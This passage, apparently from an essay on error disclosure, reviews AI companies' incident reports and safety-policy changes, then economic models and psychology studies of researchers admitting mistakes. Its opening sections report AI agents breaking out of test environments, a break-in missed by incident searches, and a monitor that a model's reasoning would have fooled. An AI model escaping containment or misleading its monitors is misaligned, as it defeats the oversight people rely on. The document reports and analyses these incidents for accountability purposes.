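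Anthropic also admitted that its search for incidents had missed one, a break-in from January 2026. The AI agents it used to search about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set that included the break-in. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

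Anthropic still maintains that the incidents don't represent a new kind of misalignment, a judgement that is partly about its own products. To let others check that judgement, the company published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. METR gets at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

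The September findings also affect how people should read Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it issues with its models. Earlier cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. Anthropic put the more serious findings in a separate post and said it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings outside the cards. A reader who starts with a system card could easily miss such a post unless the card links to it.

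### Anthropic's safety policy

The most detailed public record of a company's broken and changed promises concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four shortfalls, which remain on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

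| Shortfall | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | Extended the limit to six months |
| It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy | Reworded the ambiguous passage |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Began to track such gaps |
| It had not designed the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin | Noted in the policy that it couldn't yet predict such margins confidently |

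Few companies publish anything this specific about breaking their own rules. In three of the four cases, though, Anthropic changed the rule. That is reasonable for a three-day delay, especially if rushing would make the test worse, but it means the same practice would now comply. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case, and nobody outside the company checked whether the list was complete.

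Anthropic changed the policy much more on February 24, 2026. Under the old policy, it could not go ahead with a sufficiently dangerous model until the matching safeguards were ready, which could have forced it to pause. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public, nonbinding goals.

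Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but in biology, for example, its models passed the quick tests and slower studies remained inconclusive. It had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign states "currently not possible". The policy itself adds that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in The Greek Courier, 2026).

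The first two reasons are admissions that Anthropic's forecasts were wrong. They explain why the company wanted a different policy, but people who relied on the old one had expected it to hold in difficult circumstances. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even if Anthropic follows the new policy in full, it contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had raised a similar concern about an earlier change, asking what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that changes need approval from the board, in consultation with a trust set up to hold the company accountable. That process may prevent careless changes, but it doesn't give the public a chance to object.

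*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop such policies, argues that the policies didn't have to be ironclad commitments, because the embarrassment of falling short would push companies to prepare. But embarrassment works only if people notice the failure, and Anthropic's record makes the largest change hard to notice. Its update page keeps every old version and links to marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions, but not for version 3.0. The page's entry for that version doesn't mention pausing, and the announcement doesn't contain the word "pause". In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

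The Roadmap is easier to grade. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes Anthropic's statement that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic has also promised to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. On May 5, 2026, ten days before the deadline for the first phase of an ambitious security project, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30. It said it had shifted resources to a broader security goal, which it expected to do more good. That may well have been the right choice, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed its priorities or is running late, and the promise covers only the second case.

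Outsiders have alleged at least one breach of the new policy. According to an AI-written news summary credited to Smith, a LessWrong post argues that Anthropic should have published a discussion of how Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to outside partners, affected its risk analysis. The relevant clause applies when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already covered, so the allegation depends partly on whether a release to partners counts as public. Anthropic revised its approach to such updates in version 3.3, in May, but the update page doesn't say whether the allegation played any part.

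Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap that the company had not previously noticed in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. The blogger thezvi, who had dismissed the new commitments, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He made this conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

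### Pressures for and against disclosure

The risk of lawsuits gives companies the clearest reason to keep quiet about their errors. In American courts, plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it. The rules of evidence bar them from using a later repair to prove negligence, but often not from using the company's analysis of what went wrong. OpenAI's statement that "this was the wrong call" is therefore useful to a plaintiff, though its decision to fix the model might not be. Warning about the dangers of AI carries a similar risk. When Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in November 2026 to stop them from building more advanced models, they cited the companies' leaders on those dangers.

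Selling shares to the public gives a company reasons both to disclose its errors and to withhold them. In the United States, the company must tell investors about material risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them or leaves out something important. This favours disclosing a serious error in the prospectus. But prospectuses tend to describe risks in general terms, and lawyers restrict what the company publishes elsewhere around the time of the sale. Anthropic, which was heading for a share sale in late 2026, has more to lose from a frank blog post than it did as a small research company.

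California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalises large AI developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company that repeats a claim after learning that it is false can't easily use this exemption. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days. These rules encourage correction, but they also encourage vagueness, because making fewer commitments reduces the risk of misreporting them. Anthropic meets the law's requirements partly through a separate compliance document, so missing a Roadmap goal wouldn't necessarily break the law.

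SB 53's incident rules add less to the public record. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. The definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers outside tests. Anthropic's four incidents happened during tests and apparently injured nobody, so the law may not have required the company to report them. Google made one of its disclosures to a city government instead. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google testified under oath at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 that its AI agents had escaped test environments three times.

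When one company discloses its errors, it becomes easier for others to follow. A company that reports an incident alone may look uniquely careless, but less so once its competitors report the same thing. Anthropic published its July account nine days after OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews.

Outside evaluators can take part of the decision about what to disclose away from the company. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models was very low but not negligible, and Anthropic released METR's independent review alongside it. A year later, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto publication.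 In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, which publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Agreements with outside evaluators favour disclosure more than a company's promise to report on itself, because an evaluator can publish an error that the company would prefer to leave out. But evaluators depend on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes their findings may not renew the agreement. Redactions are less of a problem if the report marks them, since readers then know that something is missing.

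## When it pays a researcher to admit an error

Lawsuits and share sales complicate a company's decision about whether to disclose an error. An individual researcher faces a simpler version of this decision, and a small model shows what it depends on.

### The cost of silence

Suppose an author knows that one of their published claims is wrong and nobody else has noticed. Admitting the error costs the author d, which covers the embarrassment, the work of writing a correction and any trust that readers withdraw. Silence costs nothing unless others find out, which happens with probability p and costs h. On average, then, silence costs p × h, and an author who considers only these costs will admit the error when

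d < p × h

Suppose d is 2 and h is 10. If p is 0.1, the expected loss from silence is 1, which is less than the loss of 2 from admitting the error, so the author does better to keep quiet. If p is 0.3, the expected loss from silence rises to 3, and admission is the smaller loss. The author's best choice changes at p = d/h, which is 0.2 here.

The rule comes from the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) studied offenders who can report themselves, such as companies that release hazardous substances. In their model, offenders report themselves if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the average penalty for staying silent.

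Reforms can change any of the three quantities:

| Situation | d | p | h | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Silence |
| Bounties or open data make discovery likelier | 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Admission |
| Readers and employers reward candour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Admission |
| Readers punish concealment more | 2 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | Admission |
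| Readers punish every error more | 6 | 0.1 | 14 | 1.4 | Silence |

In the last row, the original h of 10 consists of 2 for making the error and 8 for hiding it. If readers triple the penalty for making the error but leave the penalty for hiding it unchanged, d rises to 6 and h to 14, and the author should now admit the error only if the chance of discovery is above 43%. Punishing errors more harshly therefore encourages researchers to hide them, as *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* also argues.

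A bounty raises p, the chance of discovery, only if outsiders can examine the work, as they could with the AI Futures Project's code but not with FrontierMath's private problems. This chance also depends on how long the author expects to care about being found out. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding an error each year, p is about 10% over two years and 23% over five. With d at 2 and h at 10, an author who plans to leave the field in two years would keep quiet, but one who plans to stay for five would admit the error.

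Lowering d also weakens the deterrent against offending, because an offender can confess and take the smaller penalty. Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for reporting equal to the average penalty for silence, or slightly below it, so that people report themselves but have almost as much reason as before not to offend. For a researcher, the closest equivalent to offending is publishing without checking carefully. At the starting point in the table, a d of 0.9 would be enough to bring out the admission, while a d of zero would remove the author's selfish reason to check. That danger seems small, since most researchers don't publish errors on purpose. A bigger difficulty is that thousands of readers, employers and reviewers set d and h through their reactions, and no authority sets them the way a legislature sets fines.

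Authors may also misjudge the numbers. The real d could be lower than they fear, since *Costly Collaborations* (2014) found that authors who retracted a paper for error lost slightly less scientific impact than a comparison group. The model leaves out conscience and the harm to everyone who builds on the false claim, so the choice that best serves an author can do great harm to the field.

### When silence counts as bad news

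So far, readers learn nothing from an author's silence. Two economists showed in 1981 that under certain conditions they should learn everything from it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie but can say as little as they like. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number.

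*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version. A salesman can always reveal all the facts, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it makes buyers think at least as well of the product as the facts would. Buyers' estimates are therefore never too low. Rational buyers who understand the salesman's motives are also right on average, so their estimates can't be too high either, and they end up knowing everything relevant.

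If the theorem applied to research, nobody would need to ask for ledgers, because readers would assume the worst about any author who kept quiet. The theorem requires disclosure to be free and the audience to know that the seller has the facts. Milgrom acknowledged that it also requires buyers to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an author can't prove that to readers.

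Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not the business itself. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain one answer in *Random Disclosure Costs*. People can't prove they are uninformed, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news.

Authors who have lost confidence in a paper can stay silent and be mistaken for authors who have not re-examined their work. Suppose 100 authors have each written one well-known paper, and 30 of the papers are wrong. If ten typical authors re-examine their work, seven find that it holds up and say so, while three lose confidence and stay silent. Of the 93 silent authors, 63 have sound papers, so readers should give a silent author's paper a 68% chance of being right. Admitting an error would reduce that chance to zero. If 90 authors re-examine their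 work, 63 announce that it holds up. Only seven of the 37 silent authors then have sound papers, so the chance falls to 19%. If all 100 re-examine their work, only the 30 with wrong papers stay silent, and readers can identify them all.

Most papers are neither wholly right nor wholly wrong. Suppose that re-examining a paper gives it a score x between 0 and 100 for how well it held up. Let q be the share of authors who have not re-examined their papers, c the cost of disclosing a score, and τ the lowest score worth disclosing. Bertomeu and colleagues give the condition that determines τ:

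q(E(x) − τ + c) = (1 − q) × (∫F(x)dx − F(τ)c)

E(x) is the average score, F(x) is the share of scores below x, and the integral runs up to τ. If all scores are equally likely, disclosure carries no penalty and half the authors have re-examined their work, those with scores below 41 keep quiet. If nine in ten have re-examined it, only those with scores below 24 do. If half have re-examined it but disclosure carries a 10-point penalty, the cutoff rises from 41 to 52. Authors therefore disclose more bad news when the penalty is smaller or when re-examination is more common.

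Readers also can't tell how much a particular author would lose by admitting an error. A company researcher may be silent because the lawyers objected, and someone with a permanent post may have little to lose. Bertomeu and colleagues show that such differences can lead some people to volunteer bad news. They fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, many of which contained bad news that models without such differences would rule out.

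In the model in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), people release dated bad evidence only once it is too old to lower the audience's opinion of the current situation. By the same logic, an author might wait to admit a mistake until the field had moved on. A ledger could discourage this by recording when the author first doubted the claim, though readers would usually have to take the author's word for the date.

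A public promise to re-examine old claims works better because not having looked is no longer an excuse. Rodney Brooks reviews his predictions every year, so if he left one out, readers would notice and could draw their own conclusions.

### How a ledger can punish honesty

Suppose Lab A makes 10 errors and lists 8 of them, while Lab B makes 20 and lists 2. A reader who counts entries will prefer Lab B, even though it made twice as many errors and is hiding 18 of them, while Lab A is hiding two. If funders and employers judge labs this way, Lab A would benefit from deleting its list.

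Journal publishers have the same problem. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) notes that a publisher's retraction record reflects how willing and able it is to act, as well as the amount of misconduct in its journals. A publisher with few retractions may have good papers or may ignore complaints.

Readers need an estimate of how many errors are missing from each lab's list. Outsiders can provide one by looking for errors independently, much as ecologists estimate the number of animals in the wild. Suppose they find five errors at Lab A, which had already listed four of them, and ten at Lab B, which had listed one. Lab A's list then covers about 80% of its errors and Lab B's about 10%. Lab A's list has 8 entries and Lab B's has 2, so the estimated totals are 8/0.8 = 10 errors at Lab A and 2/0.1 = 20 at Lab B.

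The method goes wrong if outsiders tend to find the same obvious errors as the lab. The overlap is then too large, and the list looks more complete than it is. An auditor can avoid this by checking claims chosen at random, but small audits are unreliable. If each lab has published 100 claims and the auditor checks 20 from each, the auditor should expect to find two errors at Lab A and four at Lab B. Yet in nearly a quarter of such audits, Lab A would appear no better than Lab B.

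Neither method deals with the temptation to admit only small errors. Lab B could list two typos and leave out a failed experiment that hundreds of papers cite. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts about a product, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A lab that feels obliged to admit some errors has a similar reason to choose the least damaging ones.

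Partial confession can be part of a deception. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, modelled an adviser who may be honest or biased and who can hide arguments but not invent them. Honest advisers reveal all their arguments, which rarely all favour one side. A biased adviser who conceded nothing would therefore look suspicious, so biased advisers concede some points. Because all arguments carry equal weight in this model, it explains why someone would confess selectively but not why they would choose small errors. Dziuda also found that biased advisers exaggerate more when the listener expects honesty, which is a reason to keep checking labs with a reputation for candour.

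Labs could reduce the temptation by letting someone else choose which claims to review. For example, a lab could report every year on its ten most-cited claims, including those that still stand, and say how it checked each one. Readers would notice if a claim were missing. But the lab could still check carelessly and report that every claim held up, so outsiders would need to repeat some of the checks. Citation counts would also miss claims that influence a company's decisions without appearing in papers.

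### Errors that nobody is hiding

Researchers can admit only the errors they know about. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed how weak methods can spread among researchers who believe their results and never cheat.

They simulated 100 labs that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. For a lab that detects 80% of true effects, the chance that a false hypothesis passes the test is

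0.8 / (1 + 0.2e)

Labs can publish new findings only if they are positive. The formulas for errors and speed imply the following results for a lab that tests only new hypotheses:

| Effort | False hypotheses that pass | Publishable findings per 100 rounds | Share of those findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In each round, an older lab closes and a new lab copies the methods of a successful lab, with small random changes. Labs that happen to put in less effort publish more, so new labs copy them more often. Average effort falls over time even though no lab decides to lower its standards.

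Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even when Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies replications and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the value of the original finding, effort still fell to its minimum. Under heavy replication, careful labs could do better on average than careless ones, but a few careless labs escaped detection by luck. Those labs had the highest scores, and new labs copied the top scorers. In the cost model, a very large h did not sustain effort because selection favoured the few labs that were never caught. Smaldino and McElreath also advise against harsh penalties because good research sometimes fails to replicate.

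Their simulation contained an error. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* that Kohrt's team rebuilt the model from its written description and got a different result in one experiment. The original code had used the starting replication rate instead of each lab's own rate. With the error fixed, labs briefly did almost nothing but replications, because these were easy to publish, before returning to careless new research. The main conclusion still held, and both original authors signed the correction. Their code had been public since 2016, but Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the mistake. Open code may therefore raise p by less than its supporters hope, unless someone also has a reason to rebuild the work.

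The model exaggerates how much careers depend on output. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge quality and that the esteem of colleagues also matters. Their historical evidence is consistent with the model. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011, studies had on average a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over time despite repeated warnings.

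Later versions of the model gave more encouraging results. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) added random audits of labs and concluded that audits could be an affordable way to improve research quality. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) found that open science and modified funding lotteries can slow the spread of weak methods.

Selection for output could also make ledgers less common. A lab that spends a tenth of its time re-examining old papers has less time to write new ones. Unless employers and funders credit that work, the lab's former students will have shorter publication lists and fewer chances to start labs that do the same.

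## Surveys and experiments on admitting error

Researchers deciding whether to admit a mistake have to guess how colleagues will react. Most of the evidence on whether they guess correctly comes from psychologists, who have asked scientists about doubts they kept to themselves and tested how people judge a fictional scientist who admits to being wrong.

### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney posted a statement that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped to report. She also disclosed new details about the study's methods. A discussion of her statement in a Facebook group led to the Loss-of-Confidence Project, whose organisers invited psychologists to submit signed statements about their own published findings that they no longer trusted. Everyone who submitted one became a co-author of the resulting paper, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*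 (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021).

The organisers accepted a case only if the original study reported a new empirical finding and the author had lost confidence in its main result. The cause had to be mainly a theoretical or methodological problem with the design or analysis, and the author had to take responsibility for it. The organisers wanted the cases that were most embarrassing to disclose, so they did not accept authors who had changed their minds only because other labs had failed to replicate the work.

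Psychologists praised the idea, and the project's website had about 4,700 page views. But between December 2017 and July 2018 the organisers received statements about only six studies. They posted a preprint, reopened the call and got seven more, though Rohrer says they had to ask repeatedly.

Seven of the 13 statements described some form of p-hacking, which means trying or choosing analyses until the results look the way the researcher wants. Others described incorrectly set up statistical models or conclusions that the data could not support. The 13 papers had 1,559 citations in total, nearly half of them to one paper by Simine Vazire.

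In the simplest case, Julia Strand and her colleagues had reported in 2018 that people found it less effortful to understand speech in noise when they watched a circle that changed with the loudness of the voice. They measured effort by how quickly participants responded. While trying to replicate and extend the study, Strand discovered that the program's timer had an unintended delay whenever the circle was absent. The delay made those responses look slow, which created the apparent benefit. Because it affected every observation in that condition in the same way, she could remove it and reanalyse the data, which showed that the circle actually increased listening effort. The journal published a replacement article and linked the original to it, without retracting the original.

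In a 2010 paper, Vazire argued that people judge some of their own traits better than their friends do, and other traits worse. She claimed that friends do better on traits that are easy to observe and that people have strong feelings about having, such as intelligence. Vazire disclosed that she had run many more analyses than she reported, picked the results with the most striking contrast, and made up the explanation after seeing them. By her own account, she "did not quite successfully" p-hack in the strict sense, because most of the results were not statistically significant.

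An outsider with Strand's program might have found the delay, but nobody could have learned from Vazire's paper which analyses she had left out. One of the main arguments Rohrer and colleagues make for self-correction is that an author can disclose in a paragraph what another lab might need a full replication to suspect. But outsiders found the problem first in at least two of the 13 cases, once when a colleague wanted to use the authors' open data in a workshop and once when another researcher reanalysed an expanded set of data.

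That reanalysis overturned a claim that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, are more likely to be managers. The original authors co-wrote the correction in 2014, but in January 2018 a major German weekly newspaper repeated the old finding. The journalist published a correction within a month of being told.

### Doubts that stay private

The organisers also ran an anonymous survey to find out how common such doubts were, and 316 scientists completed it. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% were unsure whether their case counted. Those who had lost confidence answered questions about the case they felt most responsible for. Only 17% of these cases were on the public record in any form, usually in a later paper, conference talk or social media post that the original article didn't link to.

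About 12% of all respondents, or roughly 39 people, had a case that met the project's strict criteria. That is three times the number of statements the project collected, even though the survey reached only a tiny fraction of the world's scientists.

The respondents who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

| Reason for not disclosing | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
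| Disclosure unnecessary, as the finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Concern about co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation comes last, which is surprising given how much of the debate is about stigma. But people may find it easier to tell a survey, or themselves, that they are unsure than that they are afraid. Some written answers were blunter. In *The Loss-of-Confidence Project*, Rohrer's slides about the survey, one respondent says that disclosure "would hurt my career plans", and another had not found time to redo analyses they knew were wrong. A doctoral student described pressure from a supervisor to use questionable methods and planned to leave science anyway.

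If the 68% answered honestly, reducing stigma would solve only part of the problem. Corrections and retractions are designed for authors who know that something is wrong, and most of these authors only suspected it. In a ledger, they could write that they now think a result has, for example, a 40% chance of holding up, and say what evidence would settle the matter.

The survey doesn't show how common lost confidence is among scientists in general. The organisers recruited through Twitter, Facebook pages and mailing lists, several of them devoted to psychology and its methods. The 44% could be too high if people who already doubted their own work were more likely to take part, or too low if shame kept some people away. The 17% is also uncertain, because it describes one case per person. Rohrer and colleagues instead offer a deliberately low estimate of the number of papers affected. If a third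 of the more than one million papers published each year are empirical, and authors lose confidence in only 1% of those, that is still over 3,000 papers a year.

Published corrections are much rarer than the doubts reported in the survey. *Correction notices in psychology* found about one correction for every 100 articles. It also cites a check of 35 articles with open data, 24 of which contained at least one number that the checkers couldn't reproduce on their own. After the articles' authors helped, 13 still contained at least one number that the checkers couldn't reproduce.

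Uncertainty can't explain all of this silence, because some researchers don't admit an error even after someone shows it to them. *COMPare* studied how the teams behind 58 clinical trials responded to letters pointing out that they had not reported the outcomes they had specified in advance. Only eight teams clearly and publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and only one trial received a correction.

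### How people judge an admission

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether scientists accurately predict how a failed replication would affect their reputation. They asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that an independent lab had twice failed to reproduce a finding and had published and blogged about the failures. About half imagined the finding was their own and predicted how other scientists would react. The rest imagined it was someone else's and said how they would react themselves. In the scenario, the original scientist then either posted that it looked as if they had been wrong, or expressed doubt about the replication and stood by the effect.

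The scientists rated damage to a reputation from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more damage. Those who imagined their own failure expected an average of 2.87, while those who judged someone else's gave an average of 2.24, a large difference of about one standard deviation. Those judging someone else gave 2.09 if that person admitted being wrong and 2.38 if not, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Those imagining their own failure expected an admission to make almost no difference.

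Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage. The scientists might instead have been right about how their colleagues would react and too generous about how they would react themselves, since most people like to think they judge others fairly. The study didn't measure actual reactions, so it can't separate these explanations. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that respondents may have described what they ought to think, and that many came from Twitter, where support for replication may have been unusually strong. The comparison between admitting error and refusing to is more convincing, because the same kind of respondent judged both.

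Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, ran a much larger study of whether people judge scientists by their results or by their conduct. They described a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting finding, and asked 4,786 American adults to rate X's ability and ethics after various later events. They report changes in these ratings as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

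When X failed to reproduce the finding and published the failure, ratings rose by 0.26 for ability and 0.44 for ethics. This helped X's reputation at least as much as a successful replication by another lab, which raised the ratings by 0.27 and 0.28. When X dismissed the failed attempt, ratings fell by 0.34 and 0.29. They fell most, by 0.50 and 0.40, when X moved on to other questions without following up the finding. Smaller samples of 428 students and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though the researchers judged moving on less harshly, and many scientists do it routinely.

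The same respondents also compared a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. Far more researchers rated the first as the better and more ethical scientist, but they expected the second to get a job, keep it and be more celebrated. An author deciding whether to withdraw an exciting result therefore has to worry about employment as well as reputation.

In *Facets of Trust in Science*, Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues (2024) registered their predictions and then repeated the Researcher X scenarios with 564 Austrians. The table shows how much the ratings differed, in points on a scale from 0 to 10, from those of a researcher who had just published an interesting finding.

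| What happened next | Competence | Ethics | Finding is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another lab replicated it | +0.55 | +0.43 | +1.18 |
| Another lab failed to replicate it | −0.94 | −0.56 | −1.17 |
| … and X criticised that lab's methods and dismissed its results | −1.65 | −1.76 | −1.40 |
| … and X accepted that the finding might be wrong | −0.12 | +0.55 | −1.33 |
| … and X ran a new study to find out why | +0.65 | +0.97 | −0.37 |
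| X failed to replicate it and published this | −0.31 | +0.34 | −1.04 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed this | −1.92 | −2.07 | −1.83 |
| X moved on to other questions | −1.57 | −1.36 | −1.27 |

Most of the American results held up. After another lab's failed replication, accepting the result restored nearly all of the competence rating X had lost and raised X's ethics rating above where it started. But the reward for publishing one's own failed replication nearly disappeared. The resulting changes in X's competence (d = −0.14) and ethics (d = +0.14) ratings both fell within the range Brohmer and colleagues had set in advance as close to zero. Their text mistakenly gives the ethics figure a minus sign, but their table has it right.

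That scenario is the closest to a ledger entry, because no outsider had challenged X. An unprompted admission therefore seems to do little harm to the public's opinion of whoever makes it, but it may not improve that opinion much either.

Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) found similar results with fictional interviews in *No harm in being self-corrective*. They gave 337 German speakers an interview with a psychologist who either doubted one of his old studies or insisted that it had no weaknesses. Doubting it raised ratings of his integrity and benevolence by about 0.3 points on a six-point scale, but had no clear effect on his perceived expertise or the credibility of his future work. Saying that he would adopt at least some of the reforms under discussion in psychology had a much larger effect, raising his integrity rating by more than a point compared with rejecting them. Promising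 many reforms worked no better than promising some.

A second study, with 365 people, added a version of the interview in which the researcher expressed neither doubt nor certainty. He scored 4.79 for integrity and benevolence in this version, 5.00 when he voiced doubts, and 4.23 when he called his findings definite. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant. The first study had therefore measured a penalty for overconfidence more than a reward for self-criticism. This fits the Austrian results and suggests that a ledger entry will impress readers more if the author explains what they now do differently.

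Admitting error seems to help more after a public challenge. University of Houston's *Common* describes experiments in which a scientist responded to a failed replication by admitting error, standing by the effect or declining to comment. Readers rated the scientist who admitted error highest on expertise, integrity and benevolence. The wording may matter too. Neuroscience News' *Public Trust in Scientists Grows with Intellectual Humility* reports that people trust scientists they see as humble, but that scientists' direct attempts to show humility often failed to raise trust and sometimes backfired.

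However, a failed replication can damage a researcher's reputation before the researcher admits any error. Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022), in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, showed 266 working adults and 252 students a news story in which a psychologist's famous experiment either replicated or didn't. The failure lowered ratings of the psychologist's competence (d = 0.98 among the adults and 0.66 among the students). It also lowered ratings of integrity (d = 0.91 in both groups), although a failed replication is weak evidence of dishonesty. The adults were less interested in attending the psychologist's lectures, and the students were less interested in taking the psychologist's classes or working in the lab.

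These effects are larger than those in the Researcher X studies partly because Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues compared failure with success, not with having no news. The Austrian figures suggest how much of that difference is a penalty for failure. Success added 0.55 points for competence and failure took away 0.94, or about 63% of the total. The psychologist in the news story never responded, so the experiment doesn't show whether admitting the error would have helped. It does show that scientists have good reason to fear a failed replication, even if they exaggerate how much it will hurt them.

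### From strangers to colleagues

Most of the experiments compare admitting an error with denying it after another lab has made the problem public, so the chance of discovery in the cost model is 100%. A researcher with a private doubt about their own published work can usually also say nothing and keep an undamaged reputation. Two comparisons come closer to that choice: the Austrian scenario in which X publishes a failed replication of X's own work, and the interview with a neutral version. In both, admitting the error did almost no harm to the scientist's reputation, but the judges were mostly members of the public who would never hire or fund the scientist.

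In the Researcher X studies, each person also rated all of the scenarios, so respondents saw gracious and defensive responses side by side and could tell which they were supposed to prefer. Colleagues usually see only the response the author chose, and they know much more about the author than respondents know about Researcher X. The studies by Ebersole and colleagues and by Fetterman and Sassenberg leave open how an author's earlier reputation affects the outcome. An established researcher may be able to admit an error that would end a doctoral student's chances of a job.

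Researchers who have admitted errors report mixed experiences. *Opening the black box of article retractions* surveyed authors who had retracted papers because of data-handling mistakes. Colleagues encouraged some of them to come forward, and one was pleasantly surprised by the journal's understanding. Others said their peers called them self-saboteurs. One now tells students never to admit errors. By contrast, Rohrer's slides cite a 2018 study by Hosseini and colleagues in which researchers who had retracted their own papers said their fears of lasting damage had proved unfounded. Neither group includes researchers who expected the worst and stayed silent, and whose fears may have been justified in their own workplaces.

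AI safety is a small field, in which an author's next employer, funder and reviewer may all know one another. An average rating from strangers is a poor guide to how these few people will decide. Suppose nine in ten colleagues would think no less of a candidate for admitting an error, and a hiring panel of five must be unanimous. If the panel members judge independently, 41% of such panels would include at least one person who holds the error against the candidate. But people in a small field talk to each other, so their views wouldn't be independent, and one influential person's reaction, good or bad, could spread to all five.

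Close contact could also make honesty more valuable, because people who expect to work together for years have more reason to notice who volunteers bad news and whose results they can build on. But it makes embarrassing a colleague riskier, since in a small field a co-author may review the next grant application. In the Loss-of-Confidence survey, a third of the respondents who had not made their loss of confidence public worried about their co-authors' feelings. No experiment described here measured either effect.

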